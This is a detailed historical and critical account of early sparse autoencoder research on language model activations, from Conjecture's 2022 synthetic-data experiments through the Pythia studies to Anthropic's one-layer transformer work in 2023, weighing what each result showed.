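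The assumption that features are directions passed a test in 2023. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the paper, and other researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations, but linear probes could not. Chris Olah, another co-author, suggested that the model might be using different features from the ones the probes were trained to detect. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes worked well when trained to detect "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" instead of black and white. Nanda notes in a comment on the paper's web page that Olah's prediction went against the evidence available at the time. The episode also shows a weakness of probes, since the first linear ones failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. It doesn't bear on superposition, because a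 board of 64 squares needs few features compared with the width of a transformer.

Evidence that a decomposition would be useful had to come from other work. Elhage and colleagues didn't decompose any activations, even those of their own toy networks, and they didn't compare any method with a probe on any task. Their most practical contribution to the bet was an experiment that took little compute. Anyone could now generate data with known features in superposition, train a sparse autoencoder on it, and count how many of the features it recovered. If the method failed on sparse, independent features that matched its assumptions, there would be little reason to try it on a language model.

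## December 2022 to August 2023: known features recovered from synthetic data, unclear results on real models

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran this test within three months and published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in December 2022. They had not been confident that the method would work, because the loss rewards accurate copies and low activations, and they thought training might find directions that did well on both but were not the ones in the data. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder found the right ones. They also tried the method on a small language model, where the results were much harder to interpret.

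### Synthetic data with 512 known features

Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, which makes two features per dimension. Each data point was a weighted sum of about five of these directions on average, with weights between 0 and 1. They wanted the data to resemble real activations, so they made some features more common than others and tried to make features occur together. For this they used a four-step procedure:

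1. Draw one number per feature from a normal distribution, with a fixed random matrix that sets the correlations between features.
2. Convert each number to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the percentiles by a factor that falls exponentially from the first feature to the last.
4. Rescale the results so that five features are active on average, and use them as the probabilities that each feature is active.

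A commenter objected that this correlates the features' probabilities, not the features themselves, and Sharkey agreed. Suppose that two features always have the same percentile, and that the procedure draws a new one for every data point. The features would then occur together only 4/3 as often as by chance, because the average square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, while the square of its average is 1/4. In text, related features such as "this is French" and "this is a French verb" must occur together far more often than that.

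The directions also interfered very little, because two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/16. With five active features, the others together add noise of roughly 0.08 to a feature whose average strength is 0.5, so the right latents stand out. Charlie Steiner and Tom Lieberum said in the comments that two features per dimension was too few, and Sharkey accepted that real networks probably have much stronger interference.

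### Mean max cosine similarity

The autoencoder was close to the one described earlier, except that the decoder had its own matrix and the L1 penalty was an average over the latents instead of a sum. To measure how many of the true features it had found, Sharkey and colleagues used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each ground-truth feature, one takes the similarity of the best-matching latent, and then averages over the features:

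MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, fⱼ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the ground-truth features and the f's are the latents' decoder directions. For example, suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the autoencoder learns (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The best match for the first feature has a similarity of 0.8, and the other two have perfect matches. The MMCS is (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.93.

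If the autoencoder also has a fourth latent at (0.6, −0.8), which is not close to any of the features, the score is still 0.93, because MMCS measures whether the true features are somewhere in the dictionary and does not penalise spurious latents. This is a serious gap when using the method on a real model, where nobody can tell spurious latents from correct ones. Sharkey and colleagues noted a related flaw, that the measure ignores duplicates.

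Middling scores are hard to interpret too. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each but can't be used to tell them apart. Even 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With one latent per feature, the autoencoder recovered the features well when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Much higher coefficients left too few latents active, and much lower ones left too many. With too many active, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input accurately but recover the features poorly, so Sharkey and colleagues warned that a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right features.

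Dictionaries with one to eight times the correct number of latents recovered almost all the features, though recovery declined slowly as the dictionaries grew. This was probably the most encouraging result for work on real models, where the number of features is unknown.

Larger dictionaries seemed to need a higher L1 coefficient, which would have made tuning harder. Steiner correctly suspected that the loss was being divided by the number of latents. Because the penalty was averaged over the latents, the penalty for the same activations was only an eighth as large in a dictionary eight times the size, so the coefficient had to be eight times higher to compensate. Sharkey at first defended the averaging as practical, but later called it "pretty silly".

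These results should have made a careful reader much more confident that a sparse autoencoder can find sparse features when they exist and interfere only mildly. Compressed sensing theory had not settled whether one matrix multiplication and a ReLU would be enough to recover the features, but they were enough on these data.

Later work has shown how much the recovery of known features depends on easy conditions in the synthetic data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes toy experiments with correlated features and an autoencoder limited to a few latents at a time. In these experiments, an autoencoder with exactly the right latents has a worse reconstruction error than one whose latents mix correlated features, so choosing by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic data with known features, reproduces several problems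 that researchers had seen on language models, including poor results from probing with latents. Nobody knew this in 2022, but anyone who could run the original experiment could also have run it on toy data with strong correlations.

### Three checks that don't need the true features

Researchers cannot compute the MMCS with the ground truth on a real model, so they cannot use it to choose the L1 coefficient or the number of latents. Sharkey and colleagues looked for patterns in the synthetic results that would also be visible on a real model.

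One way to estimate the number of features was to count dead latents, which never activate on any input. In the synthetic data, hardly any latents died when there were no more latents than features. Researchers could therefore enlarge the dictionary until latents began to die and take its size at that point as the estimate.

Another sign was a plateau in the losses. As the L1 coefficient rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term was also roughly flat for a while before it fell to zero. The autoencoder had recovered the features well at L1 coefficients where both were flat.

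They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, using MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the ground truth. They expected agreement to peak when the smaller dictionary had the correct size, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. The synthetic results don't quite fit this, since agreement was also very high for some dictionaries that were too small and seems to have been highest at half the correct size. Those dictionaries had probably learned the most common features correctly and left out the rest. If so, agreement can show that some latents are reproducible, but not that the dictionary is complete.

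Agreement between two autoencoders also can't show that the latents are right, since autoencoders trained with the same loss on similar data may make the same mistake. One commenter proposed checking for false positives by running the method on data with hardly any features, such as random points in a square. Sharkey was curious to see the result, and the idea looks even better now that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) has reported broadly similar quality metrics for trained and random transformers.

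### The first attempt on a language model

For the real data, Sharkey and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions on text from Wikipedia. They then trained autoencoders of many sizes on the activations of its MLP layers. The second layer, which they considered roughly typical, gave these results:

| Check | Synthetic data | Language model |
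|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear when there are more latents than features | None, even with more than 100,000 latents |
| Losses | A clear plateau where recovery is good | A sharp drop at about 1,000 latents and a flat region around 32,000, but no clear optimum |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | High near the correct size | Never above about 0.4 |

The three checks should have agreed on the number of features, but they did not. A researcher from Anthropic commented that a team there had been training similar autoencoders and had also seen clear bends in its losses on synthetic data, but none so far on real data. A bug in Conjecture's code was therefore unlikely to explain the difference between synthetic and real data.

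Sharkey and colleagues offered several explanations for the unclear results on real models. The dictionaries might have been too small, or training might have stopped before the latents had settled. The synthetic data might also have been too unlike real activations. It had only two features per dimension and no background noise, and its random directions had negative as well as positive entries, while MLP activations are usually positive. If any of these was the reason, more computing time or better synthetic data would solve the problem.

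A more worrying explanation was that a language model might not have consistent ground-truth features at all. If a feature were a spread of directions instead of a single one, a dictionary of fixed directions would be at best an approximation. Sharkey and colleagues suggested testing this by adding jitter to the feature directions in the synthetic data and checking whether the plots began to look like those from the language model. This was a sensible proposal because it could have distinguished this explanation from the harmless ones.

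### "Over 100,000 features"

If the absence of dead latents meant that the dictionary was still too small, the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or over 400 per dimension. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence for this very weak and asked readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt". Their appendix gives a good reason for doubt, because dead latents appeared in the first layer at around 10,000 latents but not in larger dictionaries. This made them suspect that they had trained the larger ones for too short a time, in which case latents may not have had time to die.

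They nevertheless extrapolated the figure to larger models and concluded that extracting the features might require more computing power than training the model. A rough calculation shows why. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has a residual stream of 12,288 dimensions. At 400 latents per dimension, an autoencoder for one layer would need about 5 million latents and 120 billion weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers and only 175 billion weights in total.

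Sharkey and colleagues wrote that this cost made models without superposition look "increasingly attractive". They had just shown that the method worked on synthetic data, but they did not recommend that the field commit to it. They planned to continue, mainly because the remaining questions about small models did not look hard to answer.

Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number. He wrote in a comment that many people had read too much into it, and that he strongly suspected the autoencoders had been undertrained. He estimated that the report as a whole had advanced this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

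The report's attempt to extend the synthetic results to a language model should have made a reader in December 2022 slightly less confident that the method would work on language models. But the failure could be explained in several ways that didn't count against the method, and each could be tested quickly. The report justified another few months of work, but not much beyond that.

### A smaller model in April 2023

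In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented results from a much smaller transformer in *Minor sparse coding update*. This transformer also had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP layers had 64 neurons. They made the synthetic data harder, with eight features per dimension, and changed how quickly the features became rarer. The plots from the synthetic data and the transformer's activations now looked much more alike. They very tentatively estimated that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features.

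They suspected that undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch, but the update doesn't establish this because they had also changed the synthetic data and the language model. A small model probably has fewer features, which makes it easier to build a large enough dictionary and train it properly. The better match could come from the smaller model, the new synthetic data, or longer training.

The slides also contain the first labels for latents from this line of work. Sharkey and colleagues listed a random sample of 31, which is better evidence than the factors that Yun and colleagues had chosen as typical. Some are very specific, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", one for the decimal point in inequalities and one for Greek letters. But Sharkey and colleagues marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and one as broken or unclear. At least five more have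 descriptions that join unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". That leaves at most 19 of 31 (about 61%) with a single clear meaning, which roughly fits their estimate of 600 features that are easy to label.

The 61% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Sharkey and colleagues had not yet labelled a sample of neurons or random directions in the same way, and listed that comparison as a next step. Without it, the labels were a reason to think the method could still work despite the earlier failure, but only weak evidence that the autoencoder had improved on the neurons.

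### Superposition in real language models

It was also still uncertain whether language models of a useful size have superposition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in seven public models from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k neurons. For a labelled property of the text, such as being in French, they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without it. For small k, they then used an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best set of k neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights and trained again, repeating this from 256 neurons down to one. They scored each probe on text not used to train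 it.

The scores show how a model spreads a property over its neurons. If a probe using one neuron scores almost as well as a probe using 256, the property more or less has its own neuron. If a probe scores badly with one neuron and well with three, the model may be storing the property in superposition, or it may be combining simpler properties. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A probe using all three would score much better than a probe using one, even though each neuron is monosemantic.

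Gurnee and colleagues found their best evidence for superposition in compound words. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning has little to do with "social" or "security" alone. They probed for 21 such phrases in the early layers and found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated a phrase from other word pairs that shared one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

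A model can still identify the phrase by combining several of these neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond to "social security" with strength 1 and to a hundred other phrases with strengths up to 1.5, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model whose summed activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token, so phrases of the same length never interfere by being active together.

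The models' weights also suggested superposition. Toy networks with a lot of superposition have large input weights and negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the models' layers. The toy experiments had predicted it before anyone looked, so it is better evidence than the observations Elhage and colleagues cited in 2022.

The evidence still doesn't prove superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Three polysemantic neurons that jointly encode a phrase show that single neurons are the wrong units for reading the layer, but not how many features the layer contains, and 21 phrases are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in such a layer. The main reason to think the features outnumber the neurons is that there are so many common phrases, and each neuron Gurnee and colleagues examined closely responded to so many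 of them.

In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to be monosemantic, for example for French text, code in the programming language Go, and US patent documents. They tested some of these neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the smallest model, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unchanged. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. A researcher who wants to detect French may be able to use a single neuron instead of a dictionary, which somewhat weakens the case for using sparse autoencoders to study broad properties of a text.

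Gurnee and colleagues were careful about how far to trust such neurons. One neuron detected the titles of academic papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but in ordinary text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. A test set with few headings would hide this problem, and the same can happen when testing a latent's description.

The study should have made readers more confident that sparse autoencoders had a real problem to solve, especially in early layers. It also made the main alternative, training models without superposition, look worse. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that superposition helps models perform well, and that attempts to do this would probably either hide the superposition or make the models uncompetitive.

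They also published code and data for more than 100 labelled classification tasks, and suggested using large labelled datasets to evaluate unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers can train a k-sparse probe on latents as easily as on neurons, then check whether one latent detects a property better than one neuron, or how close a few latents come to matching a probe that uses the whole layer. Such tests became central to the debate in 2025.

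### Replications in June 2023

In early June, a small team that included Logan Riggs reproduced the synthetic-data results and, unlike Conjecture, released its code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the results. These replications left little reason to doubt the basic finding.

The team then turned to a language model. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), a post from 16 June, describes a transformer with six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer, trained in about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13. This means it was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if choosing between 169 equally likely ones.

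The replication clarified the most discouraging result from December. An average agreement of 0.4 could mean that all latents match weakly, or that some match almost perfectly and the rest not at all. For this reason, Lieberum had asked in 2022 to see the individual scores. The replicators plotted them and found two peaks, one near 1 and one between about 0.25 and 0.4. Robert Huben showed with a simulation that random directions would produce the lower peak.

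Most latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a nearly identical partner in larger dictionaries. In a 2,048-latent dictionary, most had no such partner, and many of those never activated, but the number with a close partner was still higher than in the smaller dictionary. The autoencoders were finding a set of reproducible directions along with many latents that weren't reproducible, which the average had hidden. Of all the language model results up to that point, this one should have raised a reader's confidence the most. It makes the worry that there are no consistent features much less pressing, though it doesn't prove that the model uses these directions.

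Other results in the same post were less encouraging. With more training, agreement between dictionaries rose so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever converge, which suggests that undertraining was not the whole explanation. The latents were also spread over nearly all the neurons. On a measure of how many neurons a direction effectively involves, the reproducible latents scored 85 out of 128, and a random direction scored 82. Some toy models of superposition predict that features should involve only a few neurons, because the neurons' nonlinearity can then filter out interference. Gurnee and colleagues' phrases fit that prediction, although a k-sparse probe can only find features that a few neurons can detect. The small transformer's latents do not fit it, so either superposition works differently in such a model, or the autoencoder was finding directions that describe the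 activations well but that the model does not use in its computation.

The replicators also found that the texts that activated a latent most strongly often had a clear theme. One latent, for example, responded to letters used as variables in equations. They acknowledged that this meant little without a comparison with neurons and with older methods such as principal component analysis. They planned to make that comparison using autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts the latent's activations. They asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for this work, so the bet was still very small in mid-2023.

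### The posts of July 2023

The post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* followed on 5 July. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reported the result of the missing comparison on 17 July. Cunningham and colleagues published the full evidence in September, in their paper on pretrained Pythia models.

A reader in August 2023 had reason to take the second claim seriously because it rested on a comparison with other directions that could have gone against the autoencoders, unlike a list of well-chosen latents. But the claim was only about how easily a language model can describe the latents. The June post had proposed comparing them with the neurons and with three older ways of finding directions without labels, but not with a linear probe.

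## September 2023: sparse autoencoders on pretrained Pythia models

In September, Cunningham and colleagues extended the July comparison from two layers of one model to every layer of Pythia-70M, a public language model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They also tested whether changing latents changes a model's output. Pythia-70M is small, but it is a working language model, whereas Conjecture and the June replicators had trained their own, much weaker transformers. Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR in 2024, with Robert Huben as first author.

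### How the autointerpretability score works

Someone who reads through latents and decides which ones make sense can easily fool themselves, and nobody can read thousands of them. The team therefore used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had designed for neurons, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had published in May. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, it has four steps:

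1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the latent's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, show GPT-4 five of them along with the numbers, and ask it to describe what makes the latent activate.
3. Give GPT-3.5 only the description and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten new fragments. Five come from the strongly activating set, and five are random fragments in which the latent's activation varies.
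4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. GPT-3.5 made the predictions because scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

A low score can mean that a latent has no coherent meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. The July post, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, includes a latent that illustrates this. On a fragment listing prices in three currencies, its activation was about 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign, and 0 on the other 11 tokens. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign. If GPT-3.5 had predicted 10 for the dollar sign and 0 for everything else, the correlation on this fragment would be 0.55.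 With the description "currency symbols" and a prediction of 10 for all three signs, it would be 0.98. The latent's actual score, over all ten fragments, was 0.38.

High scores can also be misleading. In the July post, the latents from layer 2 of the residual stream scored no better on average than the stream's own coordinates. The post's explanation was that some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, for example when the text is mostly numbers. A description such as "numeric values" distinguishes these fragments from random ones, so it produces a good correlation even if it can't predict which tokens have the higher activations. The latents beat every alternative on both the strongly activating and the random fragments when the two sets were scored separately.

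That explanation is convincing, but it came after a disappointing result. By September the combined score also favoured the latents, and the coordinates no longer did better than random directions. Better training may account for some of the change, since the autoencoders in July may have been poorly trained, according to that month's post. The coordinates' relative score also fell, which suggests that the treatment of the baselines mattered too. In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the negative activations of coordinates and random directions to zero.

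### Latents compared with other directions

For each layer of the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four other sources. Two of the sources needed no learning. These were the stream's own coordinates, which are the nearest equivalent to neurons, and random directions. The third was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The fourth was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution. Activations that are usually near zero and occasionally large are far from normal, so ICA is the most similar of the four to sparse coding.

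In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all four alternatives, but their advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last layer, they were barely better than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested two explanations for the decline: either sparse autoencoders or the scoring method might work less well in later layers. Latents near the output may be easier to describe by the tokens they make more likely than by the text that activates them, and GPT-4 saw only the text. If GPT-4 failed to describe anything in the last layer, every method would get a similarly low score, which would hide any real advantage. The scores can't show which explanation is right, so in 2023 the evidence established an advantage only for the first few layers.

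The comparison with ICA, the best of the rival methods, was also uneven. ICA ran slowly, so it learned from about 4 million activation vectors, while the autoencoders had 10 to 50 million. One of the researchers acknowledged that ICA might do better with more data, in a discussion of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023). ICA also cannot find more directions than the activation vectors have dimensions.

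Cunningham and colleagues checked two other ways in which the comparison could have been unfair. A latent has a negative bias, so weak activations become zero, whereas a PCA direction counts as active on about half of all inputs. They gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage by keeping only the K strongest directions for each token, with K equal to the average number of active latents. Removing weak activations explained at most a small fraction of the difference. When they repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially in early layers.

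In the appendix, autoencoders with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions produced latents about as interpretable as those from larger autoencoders. Larger dictionaries still reconstruct the activations better, so they describe more of what the model represents. But the high interpretability scores aren't evidence for superposition, because dictionaries too small to represent superposition get them too. The scores show only that sparsity helps to find directions that GPT-4 can describe.

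### The first five latents

The scores in the comparison are averages. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five latents from layer 1 to show what individual latents look like. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so this is a fair but very small sample.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
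| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the latents as "highly interpretable" in the paper's title. Even a correlation of 0.57 means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the latent's activation. The second description is worse than having none. The fourth latent has the highest score, but its description combines a number with names and nouns, so it is polysemantic according to GPT-4. A high score shows that the activations can be predicted from the description, even if the description lists several unrelated things.

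Part of the problem is the language models that do the scoring. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's explanations came very close to the average quality of human ones, but OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the method that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. Also in September 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported high error rates for even the most confident explanations GPT-4 had written for neurons. The 2025 comparison of trained and random transformers raised a more basic doubt about such scores.

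In 2023 the score was still good for comparing methods, since they all used the same describer and predictor, but it was a poor measure of how interpretable any one method was.

### Patching latents in a larger model

Yun and colleagues had not tested whether BERT uses the factors they found. Cunningham and colleagues studied that question for latents, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should predict "Mary". They asked how few latents they needed to change in one of Pythia-410M's 24 layers to control the answer.

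The method is activation patching. The researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, in which changed names lead to a different answer. They then go back to the corrupted run and restore some of the original latents' activations:

x′ = x̄ + Σ (cⱼ − c̄ⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the restored latents

Here x̄ is the activation vector from the corrupted sentence, c̄ⱼ is the activation of latent j on that sentence, cⱼ is its activation on the original, and fⱼ is its direction. If a latent has activation 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, restoring it adds 2fⱼ to the vector. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The restoration succeeds if the model's predictions match those for the original sentence. The researchers measured this by KL divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical.

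To find the latents that matter, they removed latents from the restored set one at a time until removing one made the predictions worse by more than a chosen threshold. By varying the threshold, they got a curve showing how close the predictions came for each number of restored latents.

Recovering much of the original behaviour took only a small number of latents, fewer than the number of PCA directions required. Latents from a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty also did worse than those from the sparse dictionaries. This second comparison is more informative. PCA finds directions of large variance, which need not isolate one piece of information, so it is easy to beat. The dictionary without the penalty differs from the others mainly in its lack of sparsity, so its worse result suggests that sparsity helped to gather the relevant information into a few latents.

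Restoring all the latents still leaves some divergence, because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the activation vector exactly and the part it misses still comes from the corrupted sentence. PCA with all its directions reproduces the vector exactly, so restoring all of them brings the divergence to zero. Sparser dictionaries needed fewer latents but left a larger error. A researcher who wants to reproduce the behaviour in full would therefore prefer PCA, although latents are better for finding a short list of causes.

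This was the best evidence so far that the latents of a language model play a part in its behaviour. But the experiment covered only one artificial task, and the baselines were again methods that use no labels. A researcher who already knows the task could instead fit a direction to labelled examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether a handful of latents would do better.

### The model-editing experiment and the missing probe

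An earlier version of the paper did include such a comparison, in a section on model editing. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether removing latents could take away a model's ability to predict gendered pronouns. They claimed that this disrupted the model's other behaviour less than earlier concept erasure techniques, which remove a chosen concept from a model's activations. The October text no longer has the section, but its bibliography still lists a dataset of first names by gender and LEACE, an erasure method from June 2023. LEACE uses labelled activations to calculate the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

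LEACE is closely related to the linear probe, so the comparison with it was the part of the project closest to the linear probe comparisons that became central in 2025. Dropping it doesn't show that the result was wrong, but the October text has only unsupervised baselines, and so no linear probe. The conclusion still describes the latents as better for "precise model steering", a claim that by then rested mainly on the patching experiment. A year later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used concept erasure as a test again in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, and complained that earlier work had relied largely on unsupervised measures.

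### Apostrophes and closing brackets

The remaining experiments examine a few latents. One activates mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations fall on other punctuation, so its meaning stays roughly the same at low strengths. By contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes responds to other things at medium and low strengths.

When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe latent from the residual stream, the prediction that fell most was "s", the token expected after the apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. Two other latents cover the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't". The dictionary thus has separate latents for apostrophes depending on what tends to come next, which makes sense for a model that predicts the next token.

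The researchers also traced which earlier latents activate a last-layer latent that predicts a closing bracket. They removed each latent in the previous layer, measured how much the bracket latent's activation dropped, and repeated the procedure on the latents whose removal caused the largest drops. This produced a tree of latents for things that come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. They tried to find such connections from the model's weights alone, without running it on text, but found nothing meaningful.

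These cases show that some latents have a clear meaning and a matching effect, but not how common such latents are. Cunningham and colleagues found the apostrophe latent by searching for one that responded to an apostrophe in a test sentence, and it was the third they looked at. The first mostly responded to an unusually large coordinate of the residual stream, and the second responded to the apostrophe in names like O'Brien.

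### What the autoencoders left out

Cunningham and colleagues openly reported how much their autoencoder missed. When they replaced the activations of only one layer of Pythia-70M, layer 2, with the autoencoder's copy, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, as if it had to choose between 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The copy clearly lacked something important to the model, and even a perfect understanding of every latent would not explain what was missing.

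This counted heavily against the hope of listing every feature, which the paper still described as an ambitious dream. In its LessWrong summary, the team said the autoencoders had not found all the features. But it also reported a preliminary result from one layer of GPT-2 small, where an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's predictions, instead of only its activations, raised perplexity by just 2.6. So some of the damage probably came from the training method, which researchers could improve.

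The second limit concerns the trade-off between a sparse code and an accurate reconstruction of the activations, which the L1 coefficient α controls. If the activations consisted of a fixed set of sparse features, one might expect the trade-off curve to have a bend, or "knee", where the autoencoder uses the right number of latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but said that confirming it would require many more experiments.

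Their caution was reasonable, since a smooth curve could also come from noise or from features that range gradually from important to trivial. But Sharkey and colleagues' synthetic data also had features of very different frequencies, and the losses still plateaued. Sharkey and colleagues had already gotten unclear results on a language model, so the missing knee was a second sign, this time from a better model, that real activations differ from such synthetic data.

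The third limit was that the method worked mainly on the residual stream. With the right settings, dictionaries there could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before latents began to die. In the MLP layers, many latents never activated. With twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer working latents than neurons. The early MLP layers were an exception. Many latents died even without a sparsity penalty, so lowering α would not have solved the problem. Cunningham and colleagues thought that latents easily got stuck in parts of the space that MLP activations never reach, and planned to restart the dead ones during training.

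The method's failures in MLP layers were awkward because Gurnee and colleagues had found their best evidence for superposition in MLP neurons, and the MLPs do much of a transformer's computation. The results in these layers were mixed, since the latents that still worked were often more interpretable than neurons, and a better training procedure might have fixed the problem. One proposed remedy, a separate matrix for the decoder, already kept more latents alive. Anthropic's parallel paper, published in October, concentrated on an MLP layer.

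### An hour on one graphics card

Training one of these autoencoders took less than an hour on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card. Scoring the latents may have cost more, since the July post called it "rather expensive" and OpenAI donated the credits. Most of the cost was labour, which the LessWrong summary put at four months of work by three main researchers, or about one researcher-year.

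These figures determine how likely success had to be for the bet to be worthwhile. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty researcher-years would have justified the project several times over. Training runs were short, so a failed idea took up only an afternoon, and a student with one rented GPU could check the results. Because the code was public, a false claim was unlikely to go undetected for long. The evidence available in September 2023 was more than good enough for a bet of this size, even with a perplexity of 40 and several mediocre scores.

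The short training time, an hour on one GPU, was a good reason to try the next experiment, but the compute needed for frontier models was much harder to estimate. If the number of latents per dimension stays the same, the number of weights in an autoencoder grows with the square of the residual stream's width. GPT-3's residual stream is 24 times as wide as Pythia-70M's, so each autoencoder would have 576 times as many weights, and a larger model might also need more latents per dimension.

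Sparse autoencoders took little compute to train and linear probes take even less, so compute was no obstacle to comparing the two. Gurnee and colleagues had also published more than 100 labelled tasks in May that could have been used for the comparison.

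## October 2023: Anthropic's decomposition of a one-layer transformer

The autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues trained on MLP layers were mostly disappointing, because many of their latents never activated. A few weeks later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split an MLP layer into several thousand latents, most of which seemed to have a clear meaning. They made the problem easier by studying a language model with only one layer.

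### The model and the autoencoders

The transformer has one attention block and one MLP with 512 neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Anthropic trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset. That is far more than such a small model needs, but the team thought long training might produce cleaner representations.

In a one-layer transformer, a nearly linear step turns what the MLP adds to the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Multiplying a latent's direction by the model's output weights therefore shows which tokens the latent makes more likely, without running the model on any text. This near-linearity also limits how far the result generalizes because, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledged, features are more likely to be linear directions in a model whose output depends on them linearly. But they cited the Pythia results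 as a reason to expect the method to work in deeper models too.

Anthropic's researchers trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. The autoencoders ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, and most of the analysis is of one with 4,096. The researchers also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, to check whether the same latents appeared.

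### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed preventing superposition, decomposing the activations after training, or combining the two, and the team had since tried all three. The team expected models without superposition to perform worse but still be useful for research. Brian Chen, a team member, trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, which prevents superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

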